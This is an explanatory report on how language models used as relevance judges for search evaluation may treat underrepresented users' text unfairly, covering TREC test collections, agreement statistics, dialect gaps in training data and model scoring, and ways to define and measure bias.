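# Bias against underrepresented users when language models judge relevance, and how to measure it

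## Relevance judgments and the models that now make them

A relevance judgment is a label recording whether, or how well, a document meets the information need behind a search query. Search companies and researchers use these labels to compare and train search engines. For decades, most careful labels came from people, called assessors. Since about 2022, large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have done a growing share of the labeling. Researchers call models used this way judges. The term also covers reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers, and whose scores help train other AI systems.

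Underrepresented groups, such as speakers of a minority dialect, are people whose language or views are scarce, relative to their share of users, in a model's training text or among the people who labelled its data. A judge that does well on average can still underrate the documents that these groups write or need. A search engine that relies on the judge may then get worse for them while its overall scores stay high.

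### How a test collection works

Information retrieval, the study of search, has tested systems in much the same way since the 1960s. A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgments, which are labels for how relevant a document is to a query. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for every query. Researchers use a formula to score each list from its documents' labels, then average each system's scores over all queries. They order the systems by average score to produce the system ranking.

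Nobody can read millions of documents for every query, so organisers use pooling. Assessors read only the documents that the competing systems ranked near the top, and everything outside this pool counts as irrelevant. The best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run for more than three decades. Soboroff (2024), in *Don’t Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, says a typical TREC task takes six contractors two to four weeks. One older TREC task with 50 queries and 129 systems took more than 700 assessor hours and cost about $15,000, according to Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*.

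Early collections mostly used two labels, relevant and not relevant. Newer ones use graded relevance, often on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query, a 1 means it is related but doesn't answer the query, a 2 means it contains an answer that is perhaps unclear or buried in other text, and a 3 means it is devoted to the query and answers it. For the query "do goldfish grow", a passage on the price of fish tanks might score 1, and a passage on how large goldfish grow might score 3.

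The usual score for graded labels is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It rewards a system for putting the best documents first. The grade at position *i* counts for less the further down it stands:

DCG = sum over positions *i* of grade(*i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the system's list / DCG of the best possible list

Suppose a query has three judged documents and a system lists them with grades 3, 0 and 2. The DCG of this list is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The ideal order 3, 2, 0 gives 4.26, so nDCG is 4/4.26 = 0.94. nDCG@10 counts only the first ten positions.

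Two further statistics compare one set of judgments with another. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree on individual labels beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors each call half of 100 passages relevant and agree on 80 of the 100, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

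Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one set of labels ranks four systems A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs match and tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A tau of 0.90 means the rankings disagree about one pair in twenty.

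### What a judge receives and returns

UMBRELA, an open-source judge, reproduces a method that Microsoft developed for its search engine Bing. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) print the full prompt in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. The prompt contains one query, one passage and the 0-to-3 scale, with instructions to consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches a likely intent and how trustworthy the passage is, and then decide on a final score. The model returns a single whole number, without reasons. The prompt doesn't describe the person who typed the query, so the model has to infer the "likely intent" itself.

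Disagreements between models and human assessors are often about how much a reader may infer. For the query "what change did marius make in the roman empire", UMBRELA gave the top grade to a page of quiz-style clues that described Marius accurately without naming him. The NIST assessor marked the page irrelevant.

### From the 2023 pilot to current judges

In one of the first tests, from February 2023, Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5, then a leading OpenAI model, relabel all 10,828 passages that human assessors had judged for the TREC 2021 Deep Learning track. The track is a contest in finding short passages that answer web questions. Each label cost about one US cent, against 25 cents for a human label in a project of similar scope. When the four relevance grades were merged into two, the model and the assessors agreed on 70% of the passages. Chance alone would have produced 59% agreement,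 so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.26. An earlier comparison between two sets of human judgments had reached 0.52. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were relevant passages that it missed. It recognised only 1,433 of the 3,427 passages that assessors called relevant.

The system ranking was preserved much better. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) gives the pilot's tau as 0.86 for nDCG@10.

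Later model judges agree more closely with assessors on this kind of material. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely UMBRELA, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreed with the assessors of five Deep Learning tracks. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025) collected 42 sets of model labels for part of the 2023 track. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) provides a human comparison, for which eight retrieval researchers rejudged passages from the 2019 track.

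| Judge | Track and labels used for kappa | Kappa against original assessors | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (Faggioli and colleagues) | 2021, two grades | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| UMBRELA (Meng and colleagues) | 2021, two grades | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| UMBRELA (Meng and colleagues) | 2019, two grades | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| New human assessors (Parry and colleagues) | 2019, two grades | 0.28–0.31 | 0.90 |
| 42 sets of model labels (Rahmani and colleagues) | 2023, four grades | 0.06–0.29 | 0.83–0.95 |

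The tau values for UMBRELA use mean average precision, an older score for two-grade labels, while those for GPT-3.5 and the new human assessors use nDCG@10, so small differences in that column mean little. Kappa also falls as the number of grades rises. One GPT-4o judge in the 2023 set scored 0.28 on four grades and 0.43 when these were reduced to two.

UMBRELA agreed with the original assessors on the 2019 passages more than other people did. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the human study drew heavily on passages that the first assessors had found at least related to the query, and people disagree more about those than about plainly irrelevant ones. Human labels also depend on who gives them, partly for cultural reasons. The 2019 queries came from Bing's logs with no description of what the searcher wanted, and assessors from outside the United States reported trouble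 with US-centred topics.

Kappa can be low even when tau is high. One entry in the 2023 set had a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance, but a tau of 0.87, since mistakes that fall evenly on all systems tend to cancel out in the averages. Averaging also hid disagreement in UMBRELA's results at TREC 2024, where Upadhyay and colleagues compared it with NIST assessors on 77 ranked lists from 19 teams. Tau for nDCG@20 was 0.89 over all 27 queries together, but averaged 0.55 when they computed it for each query separately.

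Label agreement drops again on harder tasks, even for newer models. The 2025 edition of the same track covered retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first searches and then writes an answer from what it found. Its queries were several sentences long, and its five grades depended on how many parts of the request a passage covered. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.21 for the best judge, 0.15 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.10 for OpenAI's GPT-5. A combination of several models still ranked the competing systems much as the assessors did.

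GPT-3.5 missed relevant passages, but later models tend to grade more generously than people. At TREC 2024, human assessors marked an average of 172 passages per query as irrelevant, while UMBRELA marked 108 from the same pools. *NormasTCU* (2026), which used a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, also found that models graded higher than people, and that the most generous models agreed with people least. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 between human annotators, from 0.41 to 0.60 for most pairs of a model and a person, and from 0.63 to 0.91 between models. The models' agreement with each other was high partly because the study ran each model with two prompts and counted the two as separate annotators.

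*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier experiments in Portuguese that ranked search systems using relevance labels from language models. The rankings were similar to those from human labels for nDCG, but not for precision or recall over the first ten results.

### Where the labels have consequences

The oldest use of relevance judgments is comparing search systems, and it is no longer limited to academic contests. Microsoft researchers, quoted by Upadhyay and colleagues, wrote that Bing had relied on language models alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline metrics since late 2022. Offline metrics are scores computed from stored labels rather than from live users' behaviour, and they help a company decide which version of a search engine to release.

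Labels also serve as training examples for rankers, the models that order search results. A ranker that learns from a judge's labels can also learn the judge's mistakes. In advertising, judges label whether an advertisement is relevant to a query, and those labels can affect which offers a person sees.

More recently, language models have also been used to score answers written by AI systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes a contest in predicting which language models can answer a given question. The organisers had planned for NIST assessors to label the models' answers, but NIST instead supplied reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared every model's response with them on a three-grade scale. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) supplies a model judge so that researchers can score future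 systems without further human assessment. The TREC 2025 track had both people and a model check whether cited passages supported the answers. The highest-scoring entry got 0.84 from the assessors and 0.95 from the model.

Researchers disagree about whether language models should replace human assessors entirely. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace fully manual ones for measuring whole systems, and that adding human checks brought no obvious benefit. Clarke and Dietz reply that the tau of 0.89 falls to 0.51 among the twenty best systems, and that developers can inflate their scores by building the judge into the system under test. They therefore argue that only human labels can serve as the standard.

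### The 2024 warning

Neither side in that exchange reported results for separate groups of users. In their 2023 pilot, Faggioli and colleagues had already raised the possibility that such results would differ, suggesting that a model might favour scientific documents and rate informal writing as less relevant.

The same eleven researchers made the point about people in March 2024, in *Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*. Under the heading "Bias toward user groups", they cited earlier work on the risk, linked to training text, that language models are biased against underrepresented groups. They wrote that such bias "will likely be reflected in the relevance decisions" the models make. They asked the computing community to find ways to quantify the bias, and to make models more resilient to skewed training data, before using the technology.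 This was one of seven objections they raised to fully automatic judging, and they gave it three sentences and no measurements. In 2025 Rahmani and colleagues still listed quantifying the bias in model-made relevance judgments as an open problem.

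## Why skewed training text could produce skewed judgments

For the risk of bias against underrepresented groups, the 2024 warning cited one source, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). That paper concerns language models in general. Getting from it to biased relevance judgments takes four claims:

1. Web text overrepresents some people, and filtering removes more of what everyone else writes.
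2. Models that learn from this text handle the scarcer varieties of language worse.
3. The weakness affects the labels that models assign as well as the text they generate.
4. Human assessors would not make the same mistakes.

The argument depends on the claim about assessors. If assessors made the same mistakes as the model, replacing them with it would leave underrepresented groups no worse off.

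### Who writes the web and what filters remove

Language models learn mostly from web pages. Bender and colleagues argue that some people's writing is lost at each step between the web and the training set. Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in rich countries write more of the web. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys have found that women and girls make up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Harassment makes large sites less welcoming to some groups, and crawlers, which collect pages by following links, are less likely to find any sites these groups set up themselves. For example, few other sites link to the blogs where older adults discuss age discrimination.

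Developers then filter the pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier that picked out pages resembling Wikipedia, books and the pages linked from Reddit. Bender and colleagues pointed out that nobody had measured what else this filter removed. Several groups have since measured the effects of this and other filters.

The bluntest filter is a word blocklist. C4, a large public collection of English web pages, excludes any page containing one of about 400 words, mostly about sex. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. They sorted the pages by variety of English, using an existing classifier built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned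 English. Topics that were mainly sexual made up only 31% of the removed pages. Other removed pages dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

The classifier sorted texts only roughly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three speakers of African American English to check texts it had picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, so some of the 42% that the blocklist removed was probably never dialect writing.

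Even with such false positives included, African American English is very scarce in training text. Deas and colleagues examined 12 public training collections and found the dialect in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in most of them, and in 0.0009% of the documents in a collection limited to educational pages. Much of the text that did contain the dialect was a poor sample of how people speak. Of the C4 texts in which the speakers found features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

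Quality filters, which score pages by their resemblance to text that developers consider good, can widen the gap. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality on equal numbers of web pages in African American English and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English pages. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text. Some of the 16 filters were language models that rate pages on request, so model judges can already influence what later models learn from.

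Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. But demographics explained only a small part of the variation, and subject matter made a large difference. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points.

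Subject also mattered more than geography in *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a study of 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. One common set of filtering rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 19% from legal sites, compared with 31% from sites in Eastern Asia and 26% from sites in Northern Europe. Filters meant to keep only English pages could also discard English writing from countries where English is not the main language, because they treat each page as being in a single language.

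Public collections of English web text underrepresent some groups, and filtering often makes this worse. How much of these groups' text is removed depends on the filter, and some is removed because of what people write about rather than how they write. The effect on the leading commercial models is harder to know because their makers don't release the training text. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual filtering steps as removing minority dialects and languages with little text online.

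### How models handle the scarcer varieties

A model can still perform well on text that is scarce in its training data by carrying over what it learned from similar text. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested this by comparing texts in Standard American English with versions in other dialects that keep the meaning. To check that the meaning was kept, Yang used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Tweets in African American English had a similarity of 0.92 to their rewrites in Standard American English, where 1 is identical and unrelated texts averaged 0.41.

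The main test used 1,200 problems in programming, logic, maths and planning, each written in both dialects. The table shows the percentage of problems that eight models solved when they could reason step by step.

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | −4.4 |
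| Qwen 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | −4.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | −4.2 |

All eight models did worse in African American English than in Standard American English, including when they had to answer without reasoning. The pattern did not hold for every task. For example, Qwen 8B solved 75% of the planning problems in African American English and 69% in Standard American English.

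Yang then looked for the source of the gap, starting with tokenization. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer, the program that splits the text, may keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three. Across seven tokenizers, African American English averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than Standard American English. Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than the standard variety, so a nonstandard dialect doesn't always need more.

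To test whether the accuracy gap came from the way tokenizers split dialect words, Yang made nine models read the problems one character at a time. If splitting were the cause, the gap should have closed. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. This rules out the splitting of the prompt as the main cause, but the tokenizer could still have contributed to the gap during training, because the models had learned from ordinary tokens.

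Next came the training process itself. During training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the loss measures how badly it did. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −(1/*n*) × sum over tokens of log(probability the model gave to the actual token)

Yang compared the loss on African American English and Standard American English in nine base models, which have learned to predict text but weren't trained as assistants. The loss was higher for African American English in all nine, by 0.56 on average. Since e^−0.56 is 0.57, the models typically gave the actual next token in African American English 57% of the probability they gave it in Standard American English.

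The gradient of the loss shows how training on a text would adjust each of the model's internal numbers. If a model treated the dialects alike, the same problem written in two dialects should produce similar gradients. The average similarity between these gradients was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same direction. The average for unrelated problems in Standard American English was 0.57. Yang concludes that the same content in dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated content in the standard variety.

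The measurement does not fully support this conclusion, because the loss depends on exact wording, so changes in spelling and grammar will affect the gradient even when the meaning stays the same. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text lowered the similarity almost as much, to 0.36. Gradient similarity also had almost no correlation with whether a model solved a problem in both dialects (−0.01), so it explains little of the accuracy gap.

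Unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the gap. In a comparison on the same problems, African American English lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while scrambled characters, odd capitals and translation into other languages each lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

Yang trained no models, so the experiments can't show that scarce training text caused any of this. Dodge and colleagues found a link between training text and behaviour in another case. A question-answering model built on C4 tended to associate Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% of those near "Arab". They, too, say they have not shown a causal link. There is good evidence that models do worse in African American English, but the explanation that their training text contained too little of it is still an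 inference.

### From weaker reading to skewed labels

A model that reads a dialect less well might still label it fairly, if a rough understanding were enough. Yang examined this in ten reward models. Each model scored the correct answer to a problem twice, once after the question in Standard American English and once after the same question in African American English. The answer did not change, so a judge indifferent to dialect would give it the same score both times:

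difference = score with the standard question − score with the dialect question = 0

For eight of the ten models, the average difference was too far from zero to put down to chance. Its direction depended on the task:

| Task | Average difference | Higher score with |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 | Standard American English |
| Maths | +0.04 | No significant difference |
| Logic | −0.08 | African American English |
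| Planning | −0.14 | African American English |

These effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and the averages give more weight to models with widely spread scores. The direction also varied between models. The research institute Ai2 built two reward models from Llama 8B. The one built on the base version scored answers higher after standard questions (+0.41), while the one built on the version trained to follow instructions scored them higher after dialect questions (−0.19).

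Dialect words did not lower scores by themselves. Yang also had the models score single words and word pieces as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than those found only in standard texts, such as "regardless". Testing a judge on a list of dialect words would therefore not have shown how it scored whole problems.

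The reward-model test varied the question, but much of the concern about search is about the document. The test also didn't measure whether the judge would choose a different answer. If a question written in dialect lowered every answer's score equally, the best answer would still rank first.

Some evidence about the text being judged comes from guardrails, models that label text as safe or unsafe before a chatbot receives or sends it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails on sentences from the web. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. The other two guardrails had gaps in the same direction. Two human annotators checked a sample of 500 sentences and would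 have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of the mention itself. The sentences differed in subject as well as in whom they mentioned, and at least one training-text filter had already flagged each of them. The annotators' sample also contained extra cases on which the automatic systems disagreed.

A model's labels can thus vary with dialect and mentions of identity, even where the content doesn't justify the difference. Neither study measured relevance, so applying the results to search requires assuming that relevance labels behave like reward scores and safety labels.

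### Whether human assessors do better

Assessors have biases too, and models learn some of them. Stranisci and colleagues cite research showing that hate-speech classifiers reproduce the stereotypes of the people who labelled their training data. Deas and colleagues cite work in which people's prejudices led them to label African American English as toxic too often. If a search company replaced a model with assessors who had the same prejudices, speakers of the dialect would be no better off.

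Human assessors also get tired. In arguing for model judges, Faggioli and colleagues note that a model doesn't get bored and that earlier documents don't affect how it processes the next one. A model is likely to treat similar documents alike. It can also label text in languages for which an organisation has no assessors, and which might otherwise have no labels.

Consistency helps only when the judge is right. Faggioli and colleagues also point out that disagreements between assessors usually don't change an evaluation unless they have a systematic cause. Suppose five assessors each wrongly reject 20% of the relevant documents in a dialect, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote then wrongly rejects about 6%. If the five assessors are instead copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, the vote still wrongly rejects 20%. Using several different models may not help much,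 because many learned from similar web text and may make the same errors.

Real assessors fall somewhere between these cases, since people from the same background share some prejudices. But an organisation can recruit assessors from different backgrounds, including speakers of the dialect in question. It can also check their work, as researchers learned to do when they began paying many online workers for labels. However, *Who Determines What Is Relevant?* mentions that many of those workers now use language models themselves, so labels sold as human may contain a model's mistakes.

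Speakers of a dialect don't always agree with each other. The three who worked with Deas and colleagues agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text (kappa of 0.62), but poorly on whether a text was appropriate for a model to generate (0.19), and no better than chance on whether it reinforced a stereotype (−0.02). Speakers' judgment is valuable for spotting misread language, but a single speaker can't represent the group on questions of taste or offence.

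Assessors may therefore make some of the same mistakes as a model, but the evidence indicates that their mistakes are more varied, which makes them easier to detect and average out.

### Why the direction is hard to predict

The groups with the least training text do not necessarily get the lowest scores. In a hiring experiment by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues, described in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and minority candidates slightly higher than White men, often by a few percentage points. The researchers gave the models the same résumés and interview transcripts, changing only names and pronouns to suggest a candidate's race and gender. The result held when they reworded the instructions, removed the transcripts, or described the hiring district as mostly White instead of diverse.

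The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected. After a model learns from web text, developers train it further, partly to reduce bias, and the extra training could push its ratings too far the other way. The experiment can't confirm this because it compared finished models, not the same model before and after that training.

Dialect indicates a person's identity indirectly, whereas names and pronouns do so openly. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that efforts to make models less offensive may worsen dialect bias, because filters for harmful text remove a disproportionate share of what minorities write. A model could therefore rate a résumé with a Black woman's name generously and still misread a document in African American English.

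Scarce training text is a reason to expect more mistakes, but those mistakes won't necessarily all be low scores. When a judge can't follow a passage, its score may depend on how it usually errs. Difficulty with a dialect could lower the scores from a judge that tends to reject relevant passages, as GPT-3.5 did, and raise the scores from a judge that tends to accept irrelevant ones.

A test for bias therefore has to check for scores that are too high as well as too low, and report each task separately. In Yang's reward-model experiment, the difference averaged over the four tasks is only about 0.06, a seventh of the difference for programming alone.

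## What counts as bias, and what is error or honest disagreement

A judge that rejects a useful document in a minority dialect may be biased against the dialect's speakers, or it may make the same mistake with everyone's documents. To tell which, researchers need to compare the judge with a standard, and the natural one is labels from in-group assessors, who belong to the group of users doing the searching. This comparison can reveal ordinary error, a group error gap, a scale shift or a perspective gap.

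### Ordinary error and group error gaps

When labels are simply relevant or irrelevant, two rates describe a judge's mistakes:

sensitivity = relevant documents the judge accepts / all relevant documents

specificity = irrelevant documents the judge rejects / all irrelevant documents

In a smaller test from their 2023 pilot, Faggioli and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 500 documents TREC assessors had marked relevant and 500 they had marked irrelevant. The model accepted 237 of the relevant documents and rejected 452 of the irrelevant ones, so its sensitivity was 47% and its specificity 90%.

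Ordinary error means that a judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every group. For groups A and B,

sensitivity(A) = sensitivity(B) and specificity(A) = specificity(B)

If GPT-3.5 had a sensitivity of 47% for every group, it would be a poor judge but not a biased one in this sense. The same error rate can still harm some groups more than others. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will miss every relevant document for a query 28% of the time when a group has only two, compared with about 0.2% of the time (0.53¹⁰) when a group has ten.

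A group error gap is a difference between groups in either rate:

sensitivity gap = sensitivity(A) − sensitivity(B)

specificity gap = specificity(A) − specificity(B)

If a judge accepts 80 of 100 relevant documents for speakers of a standard variety and 60 of 100 for speakers of a dialect, the sensitivity gap is 20 percentage points. Researchers need to measure both sensitivity and specificity (the share of irrelevant documents the judge rejects) because overall accuracy can be the same for two groups even when these rates differ. With equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for one group, and 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for another, is right 85% of the time for both. However, it rejects more relevant documents for the first group and accepts more irrelevant ones for the second.

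Cohen's kappa is also a poor way to look for a group error gap, because it depends on how common relevant documents are. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, kappa is 0.70 when half the documents are relevant, but 0.39 when only 5% are. Two groups can therefore have very different kappas with no group error gap. For a similar reason, *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) uses an agreement measure that is less sensitive to such imbalance.

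One study grouped pairs of queries and passages by meaning, then compared the labels of four language models with those of TREC assessors. Disagreements clustered in certain groups of pairs, most often where queries asked for definitions, concerned policy or were ambiguous. Such errors are systematic, but they produce a gap in error between groups of users only if some groups ask these kinds of questions more often than others.

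### Scale shift

Some judges give scores or grades instead of yes-or-no labels. A scale shift is a tendency to score one group's texts higher or lower overall while still ordering them correctly:

shift(A) = average of (judge's score − in-group assessor's score) over group A's texts

scale shift = shift(A) − shift(B)

Suppose in-group assessors give three documents from each group grades of 1, 2 and 3. The judge gives group A's documents the same grades but gives group B's 0, 1 and 2, a scale shift of one grade. Group B's documents are still in the right order, so a search that returns only those documents is unaffected. But in a mixed list, group B's best document ties with group A's second best. If documents need a grade of at least 2 to count as relevant, the judge accepts both of group A's relevant documents but only one of group B's, so the scale shift also produces a sensitivity gap.

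A judge that grades every group too high by the same amount has no scale shift in this sense. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that four small open models graded documents in two TREC collections an average of 0.46 to 0.90 of a grade higher than human assessors did, on a four-grade scale. To find a scale shift, researchers would have to calculate this average difference separately for each group.

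Correlation, a common measure of agreement between scores, can't detect a constant shift, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. The experiment compared judges rather than groups of writers, but a correlation computed within each group would miss a shift between groups for the same reason.

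The shift may also vary with quality, and a single average per group can hide that variation. On two of four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, and on another set they were harsher on the weak ones.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, estimated shifts with a Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing. Nine language models answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. In simplified form, the Rasch model is:

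log(odds of the higher of two neighbouring grades) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − threshold for the grade − judge's general threshold − judge's extra threshold for the group

An extra threshold of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the higher grade by e^−0.5, or 0.61. Sachdeva and Boudol took the hatefulness of each comment from human ratings, then estimated each model's extra threshold for comments about 14 groups. Of the 126 thresholds, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments targeting Muslims, so they rated these comments as more hateful than the human scale predicted. Most models had higher thresholds for comments targeting gay people.

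The comments targeted these groups but were not written by them, and the human raters were not specifically members of the groups. The thresholds may therefore partly reflect bias in the human ratings. Nobody has yet shown that relevance judges have similar shifts, but the method would also work for graded relevance labels.

### Perspective gaps and honest disagreement

A perspective gap is the difference in how closely a judge's labels match those that different groups of people give the same texts:

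perspective gap = agreement(judge, assessors from A) − agreement(judge, assessors from B)

For example, suppose American and British assessors label the same 100 pages for the query "football results". The judge's labels match the Americans' on 90 pages and the British assessors' on 60, so the perspective gap is 30 percentage points. If the labels are numeric scores, researchers can measure how far the judge's scores are from each group's instead of counting matches.

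Neither group of assessors is mistaken, because the word means a different sport to each. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes such human label variation from annotation errors, labels given for invalid reasons such as carelessness or misread instructions. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were pure annotation errors.

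Counting votes is not enough to separate error from honest disagreement, since a lone dissenter may have a good reason. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained each label, and later checked whether the explanations were valid. The same procedure could be used for relevance. An assessor who rejects a page because she misread its date would probably withdraw the label on a second look, but one who rejects it because it covers the wrong sport would not.

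### Preference for rankings made by language models

Researchers also use "bias" for a judge's preference for search systems that resemble it. This preference concerns systems, not users.

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) had several language models reorder the top 100 passages that BM25, a keyword-matching method, found for each query. They also created an ideal order from human labels, and made damaged versions of it by swapping some of the best and worst passages. The table shows results for the 2019 Deep Learning track.

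| Ranking | nDCG@10 with human labels | nDCG@10 with Gemini 1.5 Pro labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Ideal order, two best and two worst exchanged | 0.713 | 0.783 |
| Ideal order | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| RankT5, a trained language-model ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |

The ideal order comes from human labels, so any judge that disagrees with those labels is likely to score it below the best possible ranking. But the model judge also put both language-model rankings above it, which suggests that the judge and the rankers disagree with people in similar ways. Balog and colleagues treat the human labels as correct, but if assessors had missed relevant passages that both models recognised, part of the apparent bias would be human error.

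The preference didn't extend to text written by AI. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in the ideal ranking, the judge's score fell from 0.883 to 0.868, which was not a significant difference.

Judges can also favour models similar to themselves. Meng and colleagues turned rankers into judges and had them evaluate one another. Two RankLLaMA models of different sizes each ranked itself first and the other second. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4 favoured systems similar to itself.

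Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA's labels to reorder the results of every system at TREC 2024, simulating developers who build the judge into their systems. Among the top 60 systems, Kendall's tau between UMBRELA's system ranking and the human one fell from 0.84 to 0.63. After the reordering, twelve systems had nDCG scores above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels.

Such a preference could harm a group of users if the favoured systems served that group badly. None of these experiments measured results by user group, so they are not evidence that errors differ between groups.

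### Is it bias to prefer a scientific paper?

Faggioli and colleagues feared that a model might favour scientific documents over informal ones. Whether that is bias depends on what the searcher needs. A clinical trial is usually better than a forum post for finding out how often a drug causes nausea, but the post may be more useful to someone who wants to know how other patients cope with it.

Relevance also depends on reliability. Faggioli and colleagues give the example of a page that recommends lemons as a cure for cancer. The page is on topic for someone asking whether lemons cure cancer, but it should count as irrelevant because the claim is unlikely to be true. Marking down a forum post for an unsupported medical claim may therefore be correct.

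Researchers could use a matched pair to test whether a judge rewards style. They would rewrite an informal post in formal prose, keeping its claims and evidence, and have the judge grade both versions. A higher grade for the formal version would mean that the judge rewards style, which would be a mistake unless the searcher needed formal writing, as someone looking for a source to cite might.

Yu and colleagues tried one version of this test. Because scientific writing uses the passive voice more often, they had a model rewrite passages in the active and passive voice. The four judges graded the two versions almost identically. But the judges gave lower grades to shortened passages, even when a model had checked that the meaning was unchanged. Forum posts are often short, so they could lose marks for length rather than informality. The experiment didn't test slang, spelling or dialect.

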